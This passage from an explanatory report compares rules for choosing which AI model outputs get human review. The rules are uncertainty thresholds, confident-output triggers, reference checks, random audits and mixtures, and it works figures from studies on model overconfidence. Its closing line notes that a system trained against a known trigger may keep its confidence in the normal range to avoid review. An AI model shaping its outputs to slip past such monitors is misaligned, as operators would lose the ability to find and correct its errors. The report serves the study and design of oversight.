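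The method assumes an auditor who catches every error. With *α* at 10%, the auditor reviews 90% of the errors. An auditor who detected only 55% of those, the best rate in *EduPanel*, would correct about half of all errors. The threshold rules also never review confident outputs more often than uncertain ones, so the tests do not compare these rules with an upper trigger.

### When confidence is a poor guide

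An uncertainty trigger works only as well as the model's confidence scores predict its errors. A small 2026 study of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash found that confidence helped identify errors in structured question answering but was of little help in software engineering. Because the study covered only two models and one set of software tasks, this contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.

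In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex judged whether a completed repair to a program would succeed. They predicted success 73% of the time on average over 100 tasks, but only 35% of the repairs worked. Their confidence could still help in choosing between repairs if the failures received lower scores than the successes. In Shen's results, however, Gemma3-12B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, even though the model answered 89% of the school science questions correctly.

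If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its outputs are correct, reviewing the least confident or the most confident outputs finds about as many errors as reviewing at random. The operator then needs other evidence, such as hidden tests for a program or a comparison with the source document for a summary.

### Five rules compared

Huang and colleagues' counts for the post-trained Mistral-7B let us compare most of the rules on the same data. Suppose an operator can review 5,000 of the roughly 22,000 answers, the reviewers catch every error, and all errors are equally serious. Within each group, the operator picks answers at random.

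| Rule | Errors found | Main weakness | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only (below 0.95) | 3,470 | Nobody measures the error rate of the accepted answers | Confidence ranks outputs well and errors cost about the same |
| Confidence above a threshold (0.95 or more) | 1,240 | Most reviews go to right answers | Confident errors cost several times as much, or a particular fault produces abnormal certainty |
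| Result beyond a reference expectation | No comparable figure | False alarms are common if the expectation is weak or out of date | Physics, logic or a stable record limits honest results |
| Random audit of all answers | 2,920 | Rare errors usually escape | Confidence ranks outputs poorly, or the operator needs to know the error rate |
| Mixture (4,700 below 0.95 and 300 at random above) | 3,330 | It finds slightly fewer errors than uncertainty alone | Confidence is useful but may become less reliable |

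The mixture finds about 4% fewer errors than the uncertainty trigger. But its 300 checks of confident answers would find about 75 errors, putting that group's error rate between roughly 20% and 30%. An operator who had expected 5% would learn that the threshold was far too low. With the uncertainty trigger alone, the operator could go on accepting those answers indefinitely.

The ranking changes if each confident error does five times as much damage as an ordinary one. The 1,240 errors found above the threshold then count as much as 6,200 ordinary ones, and the confidence-based upper trigger beats the uncertainty trigger. The operator would need evidence for such a large difference in damage, because the calculation is very sensitive to it.

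The table has no figure for the third rule because single trivia answers have no score to compare with a forecast. In other settings, its yield ranges from very low to nearly perfect. Re-testing in Chicago found no faults in the classrooms that had only a large gain, METR reported many false alarms, and a correctly calculated hardware limit would produce no false alarms. If honest results rarely reach the limit, an operator can add this rule to a mixture without taking many reviews from the other rules.

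A system trained against a known trigger may learn to keep its confidence and scores in the normal range, which is another reason to choose some reviews at random.
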